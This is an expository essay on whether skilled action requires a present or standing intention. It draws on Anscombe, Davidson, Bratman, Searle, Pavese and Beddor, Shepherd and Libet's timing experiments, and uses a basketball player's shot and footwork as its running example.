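# Whether skilled action requires an intention, and whether standing plans and policies count

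## What the question asks

Philosophy of action studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Most philosophers of action tie that difference to intention. Someone who raises her arm on purpose carries out an intention, while someone whose arm jerks in her sleep does not. A skill is a capacity, acquired and improved by practice, to do a kind of thing well under varying conditions. Skilled acts are harder to classify because people do many of them quickly and correctly without deciding on each one. Philosophers disagree about whether such acts need an intention. Those who think they do disagree about whether the person must have it at the moment of acting, or whether a plan or general policy she adopted earlier is enough.

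A basketball player catches a pass near the three-point line and shoots. Before the game she planned to shoot from distance early, to draw the opposing centre away from the basket. She also has a policy of shooting whenever nobody is guarding her at that range. A policy here is a general intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of occasion arises. As the ball arrives, she may intend to shoot now. She probably has nothing in mind about her feet, yet she plants her left foot just after her right and turns her hips toward the rim, and if she did either badly she would probably miss. Planting a foot is a subsidiary act, a smaller act that she does in the course of a larger one.

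How philosophers classify the footwork matters beyond basketball because people rely heavily on the line between intentional and unintentional acts when they hold one another responsible, as Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) point out in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*. Some philosophers go further and treat only intentional actions as expressions of the self, and a few have suggested that people are passive in what they do from habit or skill. The Brains Blog's *Which actions?* rejects both ideas. If the second were right, the part of the player's game that took her ten years to acquire would be something that happens to her.

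### Three uses of "intention"

The modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which introduces its subject under three heads: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. All three apply to the player. On Thursday she intends to play on Saturday. During the game she shoots intentionally, and she fakes a drive to the basket with the intention of making her defender step back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) gives the three as sentence forms: an agent "intends to G", G's "intentionally", or does one thing "with the intention of" G-ing.

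Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" just has three meanings. Speaks (2009) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that the word is unlike "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, and that a good theory should show how the three uses are connected. But in particular cases, one can apply without another. A person can intend to do something she has not begun, such as reviewing a book she has yet to open. She can act intentionally without an earlier intention, as when she waves to a friend without having planned to. She can also act intentionally with no further aim, as when she drums her fingers on purpose for no particular reason.

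The title question is how the first use bears on intentional action, that is, whether a person who acts intentionally or skilfully must also intend something. The answer depends largely on present-directed intentions, which are intentions to do something now, whereas future-directed intentions are intentions to do something later. Mele and his co-authors call these "proximal" and "distal" intentions, and they count an intention to continue what one is already doing as proximal. That addition is useful for sport, where much of the action consists of continuing.

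### One act, many descriptions

Whether someone acts intentionally depends on how we describe the action. *Anscombe on the descriptions under which actions are performed* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes a passage in which Anscombe imagines a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise, and he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where the question asks for the person's reason for acting and not for evidence or a mere cause. The question does not apply if the man can answer, "I did not know I was doing that." So if he does not know whose plank it is, he intentionally saws the plank but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though both descriptions are of the same action.

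Anscombe's longer example is a man moving a pump handle up and down. He is moving his arm, working the pump, replenishing a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there, because the water is contaminated. If we ask why he is moving his arm, the answer is that he is pumping, and if we ask why he is pumping, the answer is that he is filling the tank. Each answer gives a wider description of his action, and with it an intention with which he does what was previously described. Anscombe argues that one stretch of arm movement can have all these descriptions and intentions without a separate inner event for each.

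Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose work shaped most later theory, gave the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Davidson held that the man performs one action, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but not when described as alerting the burglar. Ordinary speakers draw the same distinction. Mele and colleagues gave a version of the story to 197 American adults, who rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 6.58 for "intentionally flipped the switch" and 1.55 for "intentionally frightened the burglar".

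For the player, this means that "Did she do it intentionally?" has no answer until someone says what "it" is. From here on, an intentional action is something a person does on purpose under at least one description of it. The shot clearly qualifies, since she shoots on purpose. If her defender is the league's best shot-blocker and she doesn't know it, "shooting over the league's best shot-blocker" is just another description of the same shot. But planting her left foot is a part of what she does, with its own timing and its own way of going wrong. Since she doesn't think about it, we still have to explain whether she does it on purpose or whether it only has to happen for her to shoot on purpose.

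### Intentions present in thought and intentions merely held

People have most of their attitudes without thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. He has the belief "occurrently" when it crosses his mind, and as a standing or dispositional belief the rest of the time, roughly as a sleeping runner is still someone who runs a six-minute mile. Intentions seem to allow the same contrast. The player keeps her policy of shooting when unguarded throughout the season, even on the bus. A standing intention is any plan or policy that a person still holds while not thinking of it.

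Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, proposes that occurrent states are active states and argues against equating "occurrent" with "conscious". If he is right, an intention to shoot could be guiding the player's arms without her being aware of it, while her whole attention is on the defender's hand. Whether intentions ever work this way is disputed. But because they might, one can ask whether she has a present-directed intention before asking whether it is conscious.

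Holding a policy can also be confused with merely behaving regularly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early, although none of its programmed strategies contains that rule or anything from which it quickly follows. A basketball player might bounce the ball twice before every free throw without ever having adopted a policy of doing so. She may just have a habit, which is a disposition, acquired by repetition, to do a certain thing in a certain situation. So anyone who explains her conduct by a policy needs more evidence than the pattern. Dispositionalists about belief, however, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the right ways, and a similar view of policies would make them much harder to distinguish from mere regularities.

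### The causal picture

Davidson's theory is still the standard account of how mind and action connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make the trip reasonable, but Davidson argued that Larry's actual reason is the one that caused him to go. At first Davidson gave intention no separate place in this account. He later accepted that people can intend things they have taken no step toward, and he came to treat intention as a state of its own. In the version now usual, desire and belief cause an intention, which causes the movement. However, an intention can cause the intended movement without the person moving intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's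 *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a man who intends to tremble as a signal to a confederate, and who becomes so nervous from having this intention that he trembles. He does not tremble intentionally, because the intention works through his nerves and he has no control over the shaking. Philosophers call this deviant causation, and causal theorists reply that the intention must cause the movement "in the right way".

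Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as causing a movement in the right way, and Davidson thought that no armchair analysis could supply an account. Some proposals bear directly on skill. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His hands would have opened the same way had the rope been stickier, so several philosophers require that the movement be sensitive to changes in the situation. Harry Frankfurt required that the causal mechanism guide the movement throughout, since a cause that only starts a movement could start a spasm. Others appeal to motor representations, which are states of the movement system that specify an outcome and, in bodily detail, the movements that reach it. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* argues that deviance can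 recur with motor representations too, so the outcome may still be an accident.

A good jump shot easily passes the sensitivity test, since the player releases the ball higher when the defender's hand is higher. This is strong evidence that she controls the shot, but it does not show that an intention makes the adjustment. A trained movement system might make it while her intention, if she has one, is only to shoot.

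Anscombe would have objected to the whole approach, because she denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature that it has at the time. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* adds that even her first heading is about what people say, such as "I'm going for a walk", rather than about having an intention. Some philosophers she inspired, including Michael Thompson, think that intending to do something is a way of already being in progress toward doing it. On that view, anyone who shoots intentionally thereby intends to shoot, and there is no further state to look for. Most philosophers since Davidson have nonetheless treated intention as a mental state that a person has or lacks, and the dispute about skill is easiest to state in their terms.

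### Four claims

"Skilled action requires an intention" can mean at least four things. From the strongest to the weakest, they are that a person who does something skilfully must have:

- (a) a conscious intention to do that very thing now;
- (b) some present-directed intention to do that very thing, conscious or not;
- (c) an intention to do something, though perhaps not that very thing;
- (d) at least a standing plan or policy that covers the act.

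If the player ever plants her left foot skilfully while her mind is elsewhere, (a) is false. (b) allows such cases, as long as she is acting on an intention to plant the foot that she doesn't notice. Under (c), she need not intend anything about the foot, because it is enough that she intends to shoot and plants the foot in doing so. Under (d), she can take the shot without forming an intention for the occasion, as long as her plan for the game or her policy of shooting when unguarded covers it.

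Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning is discussed below, classes plans and policies as intentions. If he is right, a policy could satisfy (c) as well as (d). To keep the two claims distinct, (c) should be read as covering only intentions directed at what the person is doing now. Someone who throws a no-look pass on impulse, intending to throw it but following no plan or policy, is not a counterexample to (d), because (d) requires "at least" a plan or policy and her intention is more than that minimum.

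Claim (b) is close to the Simple View, Bratman's name for the thesis that whoever does A intentionally intends to do A. Claim (c) is close to the Single Phenomenon View, which Mele and colleagues defend. On this view, a person who acts intentionally must have some relevant intention but need not intend to do that very thing. They also report that some opponents reject even this. Ann Bumpus, for example, holds that people do many spontaneous things intentionally without any relevant intention. So all four claims may be false.

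Each claim states only a necessary condition, so a counterexample would be a skilled act by someone who lacks the state in question. The trembling man is not a counterexample to any of them, because he has the conscious intention to tremble but does not tremble intentionally. Counterexamples are easiest to find against (a) and hardest against (d), but (d) may be trivially true. If a plan to win the game covers everything the player does on court, then (d) is no longer a claim about skill. Its defenders need an account of "covers" that includes her footwork but excludes the squeak of her shoes.

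The following sections test the four claims in turn. The first question to settle is whether skilled acts are intentional at all, because the Simple View and its rivals are theories of intentional action. They apply to the player's footwork only if she plants her feet on purpose.

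## Skill and intentional action: whether each requires the other

The player took years to learn her footwork, and it is as much a part of her skill as the way she releases the ball. Several philosophers argue that people exercise their skills only in what they do on purpose. If they are right, she plants her left foot on purpose, whether or not she thinks about it. The strength of their case depends partly on what counts as a skill, since others apply the word to memory, imagination and even knowledge.

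### Skill and its neighbours

In *Skill*, Pavese (2026) defines a skill as a kind of ability, and an ability as a capacity to act. The Earth and a dancer both have a capacity to spin, but only the dancer's is an ability. Some abilities are general and others depend on the occasion. An injured footballer keeps her general ability to take penalties, while a small child lifted up to the basket can score on that occasion without having a general ability to do so. Pavese counts a general ability as a skill if the person acquired it by active learning, can improve on it, and can use it to perform the action intentionally. The last condition matters here because it makes intentional action part of the definition of skill.

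Reflexes and instincts are not skills because nobody has to learn them. Infants blink at threats from their first days, in all sorts of surroundings. Instincts also resist improvement. When researchers bred a line of zebra finches from birds raised in isolation, later generations drifted back to the song of wild finches instead of building on what they had heard. Talents are innate too, but they vary from person to person. The painter Artemisia Gentileschi may have inherited talent from her parents, but she became skilled through years of training with her father and then at an academy.

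Habits are harder to tell from skills, because people acquire both and can act intentionally out of both. Pavese separates them by the kind of control a person has. Out of habit, a driver whose steering wheel is on the unfamiliar side reaches for the door when she wants the gear lever, and someone who has just moved house drives to the old address. These drivers still steer round obstacles, which Pavese calls guidance, but their behaviour has not adjusted to what they now want. Pavese calls that further adjustment agentive control. It includes being able to hold back, stop halfway and, at higher levels, make deliberate mistakes, as when an expert gymnast shows her class a bad shoulder position common among novices.

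Pavese thinks that brain damage can take away a skill and leave the habit. Someone with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of complex movement that often follows a stroke, may be unable to make the sign of the cross when asked but make it easily on entering a church. Driving to work "on autopilot" is not a mere habit in this sense, since the driver can still turn round if she remembers that it is Sunday.

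Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, bases his account of skill on control. He holds that a person has control if she can flexibly and repeatedly make her behaviour match her plan across a suitable range of circumstances. By "plan" he means any way of reaching a goal that is set out in the mental state that moves her. His example is Fish, a basketball player who means to fake right and then go left round an opponent. Suppose the opponent isn't fooled, their feet tangle, and Fish stumbles past while the opponent falls. Fish has reached his goal by luck, because his control did little to bring it about.

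Control alone does not make Fish skilled, since he might perfectly carry out plans that lose games. So Shepherd defines skill in a domain, such as basketball or surgery, as sufficiently high rates of success due to both the agent's control and her facility at forming good plans. This definition does not mention practice, and Shepherd accepts that El Oso, an imaginary eight-foot-tall boxer who has won all 57 of his fights by sheer size and strength, has "skill for free". Pavese's definition excludes El Oso, and so does the one used here, which makes practice part of skill. It matters little whether we call El Oso skilled. But because Shepherd defines skill without mentioning intentional action, his account can help show whether the link between the two is more than a matter of definition.

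### The argument from skill to knowledge

The link matters to a long dispute about know-how. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the idea that skilled people are applying truths they know. His opponents, called intellectualists, hold that skilled action does depend on knowledge of facts. Pavese and Beddor, in *Skills as Knowledge* (2022), argue for this as follows:

1. Whoever does something skilfully does it intentionally.
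2. Whoever does something intentionally is guided by relevant intentions and by knowledge of the means of doing it.
3. So whoever does something skilfully is guided by such intentions and such knowledge.

Most of the debate has been about the knowledge. The words "relevant intentions," which come from the second premise, are just as important to whether skilled action requires an intention.

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Stanley and the neuroscientist Krakauer support the first premise with the example of an archer. She shows her skill by deciding to pick up a bow, so she can choose whether to exercise it. They connect this with Aristotle's remark that in a craft, the person who makes mistakes voluntarily is the better practitioner. Ryle's clown, for example, trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but on purpose and after much rehearsal. If people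 show their skills in intentional actions, we should expect them to be able to misuse those skills or leave them unused.

This is good evidence that skilled people can choose whether to use their skills, but weaker evidence that they make that choice every time. I can hold my breath, for example, but I did not decide to take my most recent breath. Stanley and Krakauer are cautious here. They write that skills show themselves in intentional actions "typically? invariably?", and they claim only that a large class of skills is like this.

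Pavese and Beddor claim that all skilled action is intentional, and defend this with cases of success without skill. Archie is an excellent archer, but his hand slips and a gust of wind carries the stray arrow into the bullseye. He hits it neither skilfully nor intentionally. The hit might fail to be skilful only because his training did not produce it, so they add a case from Katherine Hawley. Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever she smokes she taps the packet without noticing, and he can't stand the tapping. Susie reliably annoys Joe when she tries to, and does so by exercising a disposition of hers, but she does not annoy him skilfully. Pavese and Beddor think this is because she does not annoy him intentionally.

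Robertson and Hutto (2023), in *Against intellectualism about skill*, explain the case differently. Susie's tapping is a rigid habit that doesn't respond to Joe or anything else, and this is enough to make it unskilled. If she watched his face and tapped when he looked most irritated, she would be skilled at annoying him. She would also be annoying him intentionally, but they think the skill lies in her responsiveness. Their explanation fits the case at least as well, so the case cannot settle whether skill requires intention. A better test is to look for skilled acts that nobody chose.

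### Skilled acts that nobody chose

People seem able to exercise the skill of reading without intending to, and even against their intentions. A fluent reader who glances at a street sign reads it before she can decide whether to. If someone shows her the word "red" printed in green ink and asks for the colour of the ink, she reads the word anyway, which slows her answer. Her reading appears to be skilled, since she spent years learning to do it and does it well, even in unfamiliar typefaces.

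Pavese discusses a similar case, in which people learn to hear the sounds of their own language as words and afterwards cannot stop hearing them that way. Similarly, a trained radiologist may find herself attending to parts of an X-ray that she would rather ignore. Pavese classes these capacities as habits that enter into skills. On that view, recognising a word is a habit, and reading in the fuller sense, such as following an argument or reading aloud to a child, is the skill. Stanley and Krakauer draw a similar line between skill and perceptual acuity. They count professional wine tasting as a skill because the taster weighs different factors and could give a wrong verdict on purpose, whereas nobody chooses how a table in plain view looks to them.

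The reply is reasonable, but word recognition meets nearly all of Pavese's conditions for a skill. It is acquired, improvable and flexible, but it is not under the reader's agentive control. If that is the only reason for calling it a habit, then the reader fails to be a counterexample to the first premise only because of how Pavese defines "skill". She is open about proposing a stricter use of the word than the ordinary one. The patients with apraxia also give her some independent reason to require control, since their controlled capacity can fail while the triggered one survives.

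The same reasoning applies to a basketball player with very fast reflexes who catches every pass without thinking. If he would let the ball go when catching it would hurt his team, he is in control, and Pavese and Beddor see reason to call the catch intentional. If he would catch it even then, they doubt that the catch is skilful. They allow that it may "manifest" his skill in a looser sense, by being evidence of it, much as people's careful handling of a glass is evidence that the glass is fragile.

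Robertson and Hutto find this division awkward and think it simpler to accept that some skilled acts are unintentional. Their main example is a man with a knack for making people feel insecure. He does it to many kinds of people in many settings by picking up on small things about them. He may have no idea that he does it, and may even be trying to put them at ease. But he never practised this and cannot adjust it to his goals, so on Pavese's definition it is a knack rather than a skill. It is not a skill on Shepherd's account either, because the effect on other people matches no plan of the man's, even though that account does not require practice or mention intentional action. Two quite different accounts give the same result here, which suggests that the first premise is not just a product of how one of them defines skill.

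They also mention the philosopher Silver's example of someone who twirls a pen proficiently but unintentionally. This example is harder to dismiss, because pen twirling takes practice. Shepherd's discussion of idle movements suggests an answer. He twitches a good deal as he writes, and he counts a twitch as an intentional action, though a trifling one, if it comes from an urge or a vague unease, but not as an action at all if it comes from noise in his motor system. A good twirl is too well organised to be noise, so it is probably intentional in Shepherd's undemanding sense, although many people would hesitate to say that someone deep in conversation is twirling her pen on purpose.

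Skilled animals raise a different worry, since a sheepdog presumably doesn't consider propositions about sheep. Pavese accepts that many animals have skills, as opposed to instincts such as a spider's web-spinning. A sheepdog that breaks off its run at a whistle shows the kind of control she has in mind, without using words. Whether the dog also knows facts is a separate question. Stanley and Krakauer argue that even people can know a fact without being able to state it. A punch-drunk boxer may be able to explain how to fight a left-hander only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how". Pavese and Beddor add that we readily say a dog knows it is likely to get a treat if it sits. They suggest that such knowledge could consist in a reliably formed degree of confidence, which doesn't require the dog to have a concept of probability.

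### Whether intentional action requires knowledge

Pavese and Beddor support their second premise with cases of people who do what they intended to do, but only by luck. Sam is locked in an escape room and ignores the puzzles that would give him the code. He irrationally believes that his favourite number will open the door, and by coincidence it does. His belief about how to open the door is true and guides what he does, yet he does not intentionally enter the correct code. In the second case, a wartime spy must send a signal at exactly four o'clock. She happens to check the time at exactly four, on a clock that stopped at four the previous day, and sends the signal. She has good reason to trust the clock, and her intention leads to the signal in the ordinary way, but she is still lucky to send it on time. According to Pavese and Beddor, both Sam and the spy lack knowledge.

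The best-known case on the other side is Davidson's. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor confidently believes that he is succeeding. Davidson held that if the man is producing ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. According to Shepherd and Carter (2022), the case persuaded some philosophers that intentional action does not require knowledge, while others have replied that the man does not make the ten copies intentionally. The reply has some force, because if his chances are poor enough, he resembles someone who picks the winning number in a lottery, and nobody wins a lottery intentionally. Davidson also gave little argument for his verdict.

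However, the copier threatens this argument less than he seems to. He doesn't know that he is making ten copies. That counts against the view, which many philosophers take from Anscombe, that people acting intentionally know what they are doing. But Pavese and Beddor require only that he know the means, which they define as a series of actions that makes success likely enough, with a lower standard for harder tasks. A batter can know how to hit a home run even though he usually fails. Similarly, the copier may well know that pressing this hard gives him a fair chance of making ten copies. If so, he can satisfy the second premise even if Davidson is right about him.

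Shepherd's objection is more direct. He borrows a case from Alfred Mele, who heard a knock while typing and answered the door. Mele did this intentionally, but he recalls no belief that he would probably succeed, and his intention did not need one. Shepherd concludes that a person who acts intentionally need only lack the belief that she will probably fail, and that her control supplies whatever else is needed. This seems right for answering a door. It fits Sam less easily, since he has no doubts either. Shepherd would have to locate the fault in Sam's plan, and his account does require a good plan, meaning one that reliably leads to success when the agent follows it. But typing in this number will open this door every time, so Sam's plan meets that requirement. Explaining what is wrong with Sam seems to require asking how he came by the plan, which is very close to asking what he knows.

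Robertson and Hutto mainly dispute the first premise, but they also doubt that knowledge explains anything about skill even where it is present. Jason Stanley holds that a baseball outfielder knows many facts of the form "this is a way to catch a fly ball", and that this knowledge shapes how he is disposed to move. Robertson and Hutto ask what selects the right fact in the half-second available. Intellectualists cannot say that an automatic mechanism selects it intelligently, because they hold that performances are intelligent only through knowledge. Pavese has proposed that motor representations provide the practical grasp of facts that skilled people need. Robertson and Hutto answer that if motor representations guide the movement, the facts are no longer needed to explain it.

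Even intellectualists accept that part of skilled performance may not require knowledge of facts. The patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery, improved over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Many neuroscientists concluded that people can have a motor skill without knowing any facts about it. Stanley and Krakauer reply that H.M. improved only in "motor acuity", the precision of his movements, and that a skill such as tennis also requires knowing which action to choose and how to begin it. They concede that acuity may need no knowledge of facts. The player's footwork is probably good largely because of this kind of acuity.

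### Whether intentional action requires skill

Intentional action depends less on skill than skilled action does on intention, since people do many things intentionally but badly. Pavese and Beddor describe Mark, who follows the worst risotto recipe on the internet and barely manages it. He makes risotto intentionally, but nobody would call him skilled. Pavese and Beddor conclude that intentional action requires only a minimal degree of skill at the task. Bratman also includes the relevant skills among his conditions for some intentional acts.

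The simplest intentional acts do not require even minimal skill. Stanley and Krakauer deny that grasping an object or lifting one's arm is a skill, because adults neither acquire nor improve these abilities by training, yet we lift our arms intentionally. These acts do require control. That requirement also fits the case of Archie, who is very skilled but does not hit the bullseye intentionally, because his skill did not get the arrow there.

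Ordinary speakers seem to agree that intentional action requires skill, but not in every case. Malle and Knobe (1997), in *The Folk Concept of Intentionality*, concluded that people look for skill, desire, belief, intention and awareness when they judge whether someone acted intentionally. Knobe then tested this in *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology* (2003) with stories about a man called Jake. When Jake was an expert in a rifle contest and hit the bullseye, most readers said he hit it intentionally. When he was a poor shot whose hand slipped, and the wild bullet hit the bullseye anyway, only a minority said so. But when Jake aimed at his aunt to get her money, and his hand slipped in the same way, most readers still said he killed her intentionally.

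Knobe took this to show that moral judgement affects how people apply the concept. Guglielmo and Malle's *Enough Skill to Kill* (2010) gives a less surprising explanation. Killing someone with a rifle is easier than hitting a bullseye, and even a poor shot has enough skill to pull a trigger. In their experiments, readers were much less likely to call the killing intentional if Jake bungled that simple act too. When the two tasks were equally difficult, skill affected judgements of both in the same way. So most people seem to expect an intentional action to involve as much skill as the task demands.

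Surveys also bear on the role of knowledge in intentional action. Pavese and Beddor report a survey they ran with Paul Henne about agents whose well-founded beliefs were true only by luck, like the spy's. People tended to deny that these agents acted intentionally about as often as they denied that the agents had knowledge. This pattern suggests that the two ideas are related, but it does not show that one depends on the other.

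### How much of the link survives

People can intentionally exercise almost anything we would normally call a skill, and when they perform skilfully, they are normally doing something on purpose. The fluent reader and the pen twirler are exceptions, unless we define "skill" to exclude them. Intentional action requires control, but it requires trained skill only when the task is hard enough to need it.

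This settles the question for the player's shot but not for her footwork. She could plant her feet differently if she decided to pass, or if her coach asked her to demonstrate the wrong way, so her footwork is generally under her control. During a particular shot, though, her foot may come down too fast for her to stop it. Pavese allows that a tennis player's trained reflexes can operate before she can control them, even though her return of serve as a whole is under her control. An intentional action can therefore have parts that are merely automatic, and we cannot tell which parts those are just from knowing that the shot is skilful and intentional.

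Even if the player does plant her foot intentionally, it doesn't follow that she intends to plant it. Pavese and Beddor themselves reject this inference. Sherlock Holmes skilfully and intentionally works out that Gordon stole the diamonds, but he intended only to find the thief, not to work out that it was Gordon. Their argument therefore supports at most claim (c), that a skilled person intends something in acting, and not the stronger claim (b), that she intends the very thing she does.

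## Intending to do something now, and whether the intention must be conscious

Claims (a), (b) and (c) all concern an intention a person has while acting. When the player catches a pass and shoots in one motion, she may not do anything beforehand that she would call making up her mind. Philosophers who think she has an intention anyway need to explain what that intention is and whether she could have it without noticing.

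### Acting without forethought

The usual starting point is the philosopher John Searle's distinction, in *Intentionality* (1983), between a "prior intention", which someone forms before acting, and an "intention in action", which she has while acting. In his view every intentional action involves an intention in action, but spontaneous ones have no prior intention. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, retells Searle's example of someone who is sitting in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem and suddenly gets up and paces about the room. He paces intentionally, but he formed no intention to do so before he got up. Searle (1986), in *Minds, Brains and Science*, gives the more familiar example of conversation, in which people usually don't consider what to say next before they say it.

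Searle argues that the intention in action is a real component of the action by describing cases in which the intention or the movement occurs without the other. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' limbs move by stimulating the motor cortex, and the patients typically protested that he had done it, not they. Searle takes this to be movement without the intention. He finds the intention without the movement in a case from William James, in which someone holds down a patient's anaesthetised arm in a dark room and orders him to raise it. The patient believes he is raising it and is surprised to find later that it has not moved.

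Prior intentions and intentions in action also differ in content. If I intend to raise my arm when the chair calls for votes, my intention is about the whole act of raising it. Once I am raising it, Searle holds, my intention in action is about the arm's movement and is usually much more specific than my prior intention. Either kind is carried out only if the intention itself brings about the result. So if a neighbour lifts my arm just before I do, my arm is up but I have not carried out my intention.

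The extra detail makes intentions in action look well suited to skill. The player's plan to shoot early leaves open how high she will release the ball, and something has to determine the height as the defender's hand comes up. Searle's theory also allows an intention in action to be unconscious. When it is conscious, he calls the person's awareness of it an "experience of acting".

Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, draws a parallel distinction between proximal intentions, to act now, and distal intentions, to act later. His proximal intentions are about acts, such as unlocking a door, and not only about movements. He also separates intending from deciding, which he treats as the momentary mental act of forming an intention. In his example, Al unlocks his office door every morning. On an ordinary day he has no doubt about what to do, so he makes no decision, but Mele thinks he still intends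 to unlock the door. If Al heard a fight inside, he might stop and decide what to do. So the fact that skilled people do not decide on each act is not evidence for or against their having proximal intentions. Anyone who doubts that Al has one will want to know what it adds to his habit and his reasons for going in.

### Intention or act of will

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, doubts that Searle's evidence establishes any intention. Philosophers had long used cases like James's to argue for volitions, or acts of will. The patient surely did something directed at raising his arm. Searle takes a further step when he calls it an "intention in action", and Bratman finds no argument for that step.

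The label matters because people use intentions to plan as well as to move their bodies, so a rational person's intentions should be jointly achievable, given what she believes. Acts of will do not have to meet this standard. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, Bratman describes a man who believes that his arm is paralysed, tries to raise it anyway and, to his surprise, succeeds. He willed his arm to rise, but if he is rational he probably did not intend to raise it, because he was confident that he would fail. Bratman compares this with seeing a stick half under water, which looks bent even to someone who knows that it is straight. Just as a person can have a visual representation of a bend without believing that the stick is bent, a state can start and steer a movement without being an intention.

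Searle can partly answer this. James's patient, unlike the man who thinks he is paralysed, fully expects his arm to go up, so Bratman's requirement allows that he intends to raise it. But Searle's account requires an intention in every intentional action. If the man who thinks he is paralysed raises his arm intentionally without intending to, the two cases may have only an act of will in common.

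The British philosopher Paul Grice proposed, as a compromise, that an intention is an act of will together with the belief that one will do the thing as a result. This would explain why intentions have to be consistent, since beliefs do. Bratman objects that people can intend to do things without believing that they will. For example, he might plan to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he tends to cycle without thinking and forget such plans.

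Requiring only a belief that success is more likely than not doesn't help, because planning depends on combining intentions. Suppose I think I have a 60 per cent chance of finishing each of two errands, and that the chances are independent. My chance of finishing both is then 36 per cent, so I could intend to finish each errand but not to finish both.

This dispute affects how often (c) is true of the player. Some state of hers certainly starts and guides the shot. If that is enough to make it a present-directed intention, then (c) is true of nearly everything she does on court. If an intention must also be able to play a role in her planning, she may sometimes act without one. Bratman suspects that someone who spontaneously catches a ball that a friend has unexpectedly thrown acts without an intention, although he is unsure what to say about the case.

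### Intending as being under way

Anscombe rejected tracing intention back to an initial act of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also saw no sharp division between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question "Why are you doing B?" Thompson builds on this, arguing that to intend an action is already to be in the progress of doing it, even for someone who has made hardly any progress. English usage gives this view some support, since we can say "she is crossing the road" of someone who will never reach the other side, and "she is playing on Saturday" of someone who is now at home asleep.

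Thompson also argues from how we explain actions. If the player is turning her hips because she is shooting, it seems to follow that she is turning them because she intends to shoot. We would expect this if intending to shoot just is being in the process of intentionally shooting.

The view removes the puzzle about where the intention is during a performance. When a pianist is halfway through a sonata, her intention to play it is nothing over and above her playing it, so we don't need to find a further intention at each bar that keeps her going. The view also makes (b) true of every intentional act, but it doesn't tell us which parts of a performance are intentional. For example, it implies that the player intends to plant her left foot if she is planting it intentionally, but it doesn't tell us whether she is.

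McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, keeps closer to ordinary talk of having an intention but also emphasizes progress. Someone waits at the kerb, intending to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's account, when she sees the green light, her prior intention starts to produce new intentions in action, each aimed at movements of her limbs. McDowell thinks there is only one intention. It becomes an intention in action when she sets off, and it remains directed at crossing the street until she reaches the other side, with less of the crossing left to do as she goes.

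On this account, the agent has to keep track of how far she has got, because otherwise she could not intend to go on from there. This requirement is realistic for skilled performance. A pianist playing a repeated passage has to know whether she is on the first or second time through, or she may take the wrong ending, but she does not have to know what her fingers are doing.

The view that intending is being under way has difficulty explaining how people can still intend to do something after they have gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turning. She still intends to walk home that way, although she can no longer succeed and it is doubtful that she is making progress towards doing so. Likewise, a pianist who has strayed into the wrong ending still intends to play the piece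 as written, and we would cite that intention to explain why she stops when she hears her mistake. The view also has difficulty with intentions that need no preparation, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. These cases favour treating intention as a state a person can be in whether or not her action is on course. The two approaches agree on most things when a performance is going well, but neither establishes whether the performer must be conscious of her intention.

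### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet, an American neuroscientist, tried to measure when people become conscious of an intention to move. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues describe his procedure in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (2023). Participants watched a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of "wanting" to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movement.

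Libet averaged the recordings over at least forty movements per person. When people had not planned their movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active. They reported becoming aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before, which Libet corrected to 150 because people also made a small error when they timed sensations. He concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding, and that she then has about a tenth of a second in which she can only veto the movement. Later experiments confirm the order of events. A 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues put the start of the readiness potential at 698 milliseconds before movement (from six published studies) and the reported intention at 122 milliseconds before (from 33).

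Mele denies that these figures show an unconscious decision 550 milliseconds before the movement. The early brain activity may only be a cause of a later intention, or of an urge to move, and Libet's participants usually used the words "wanting" or "urge". Libet's equipment saved a recording only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the same early activity occurred without leading to movement, as it may have when participants felt an urge and suppressed it.

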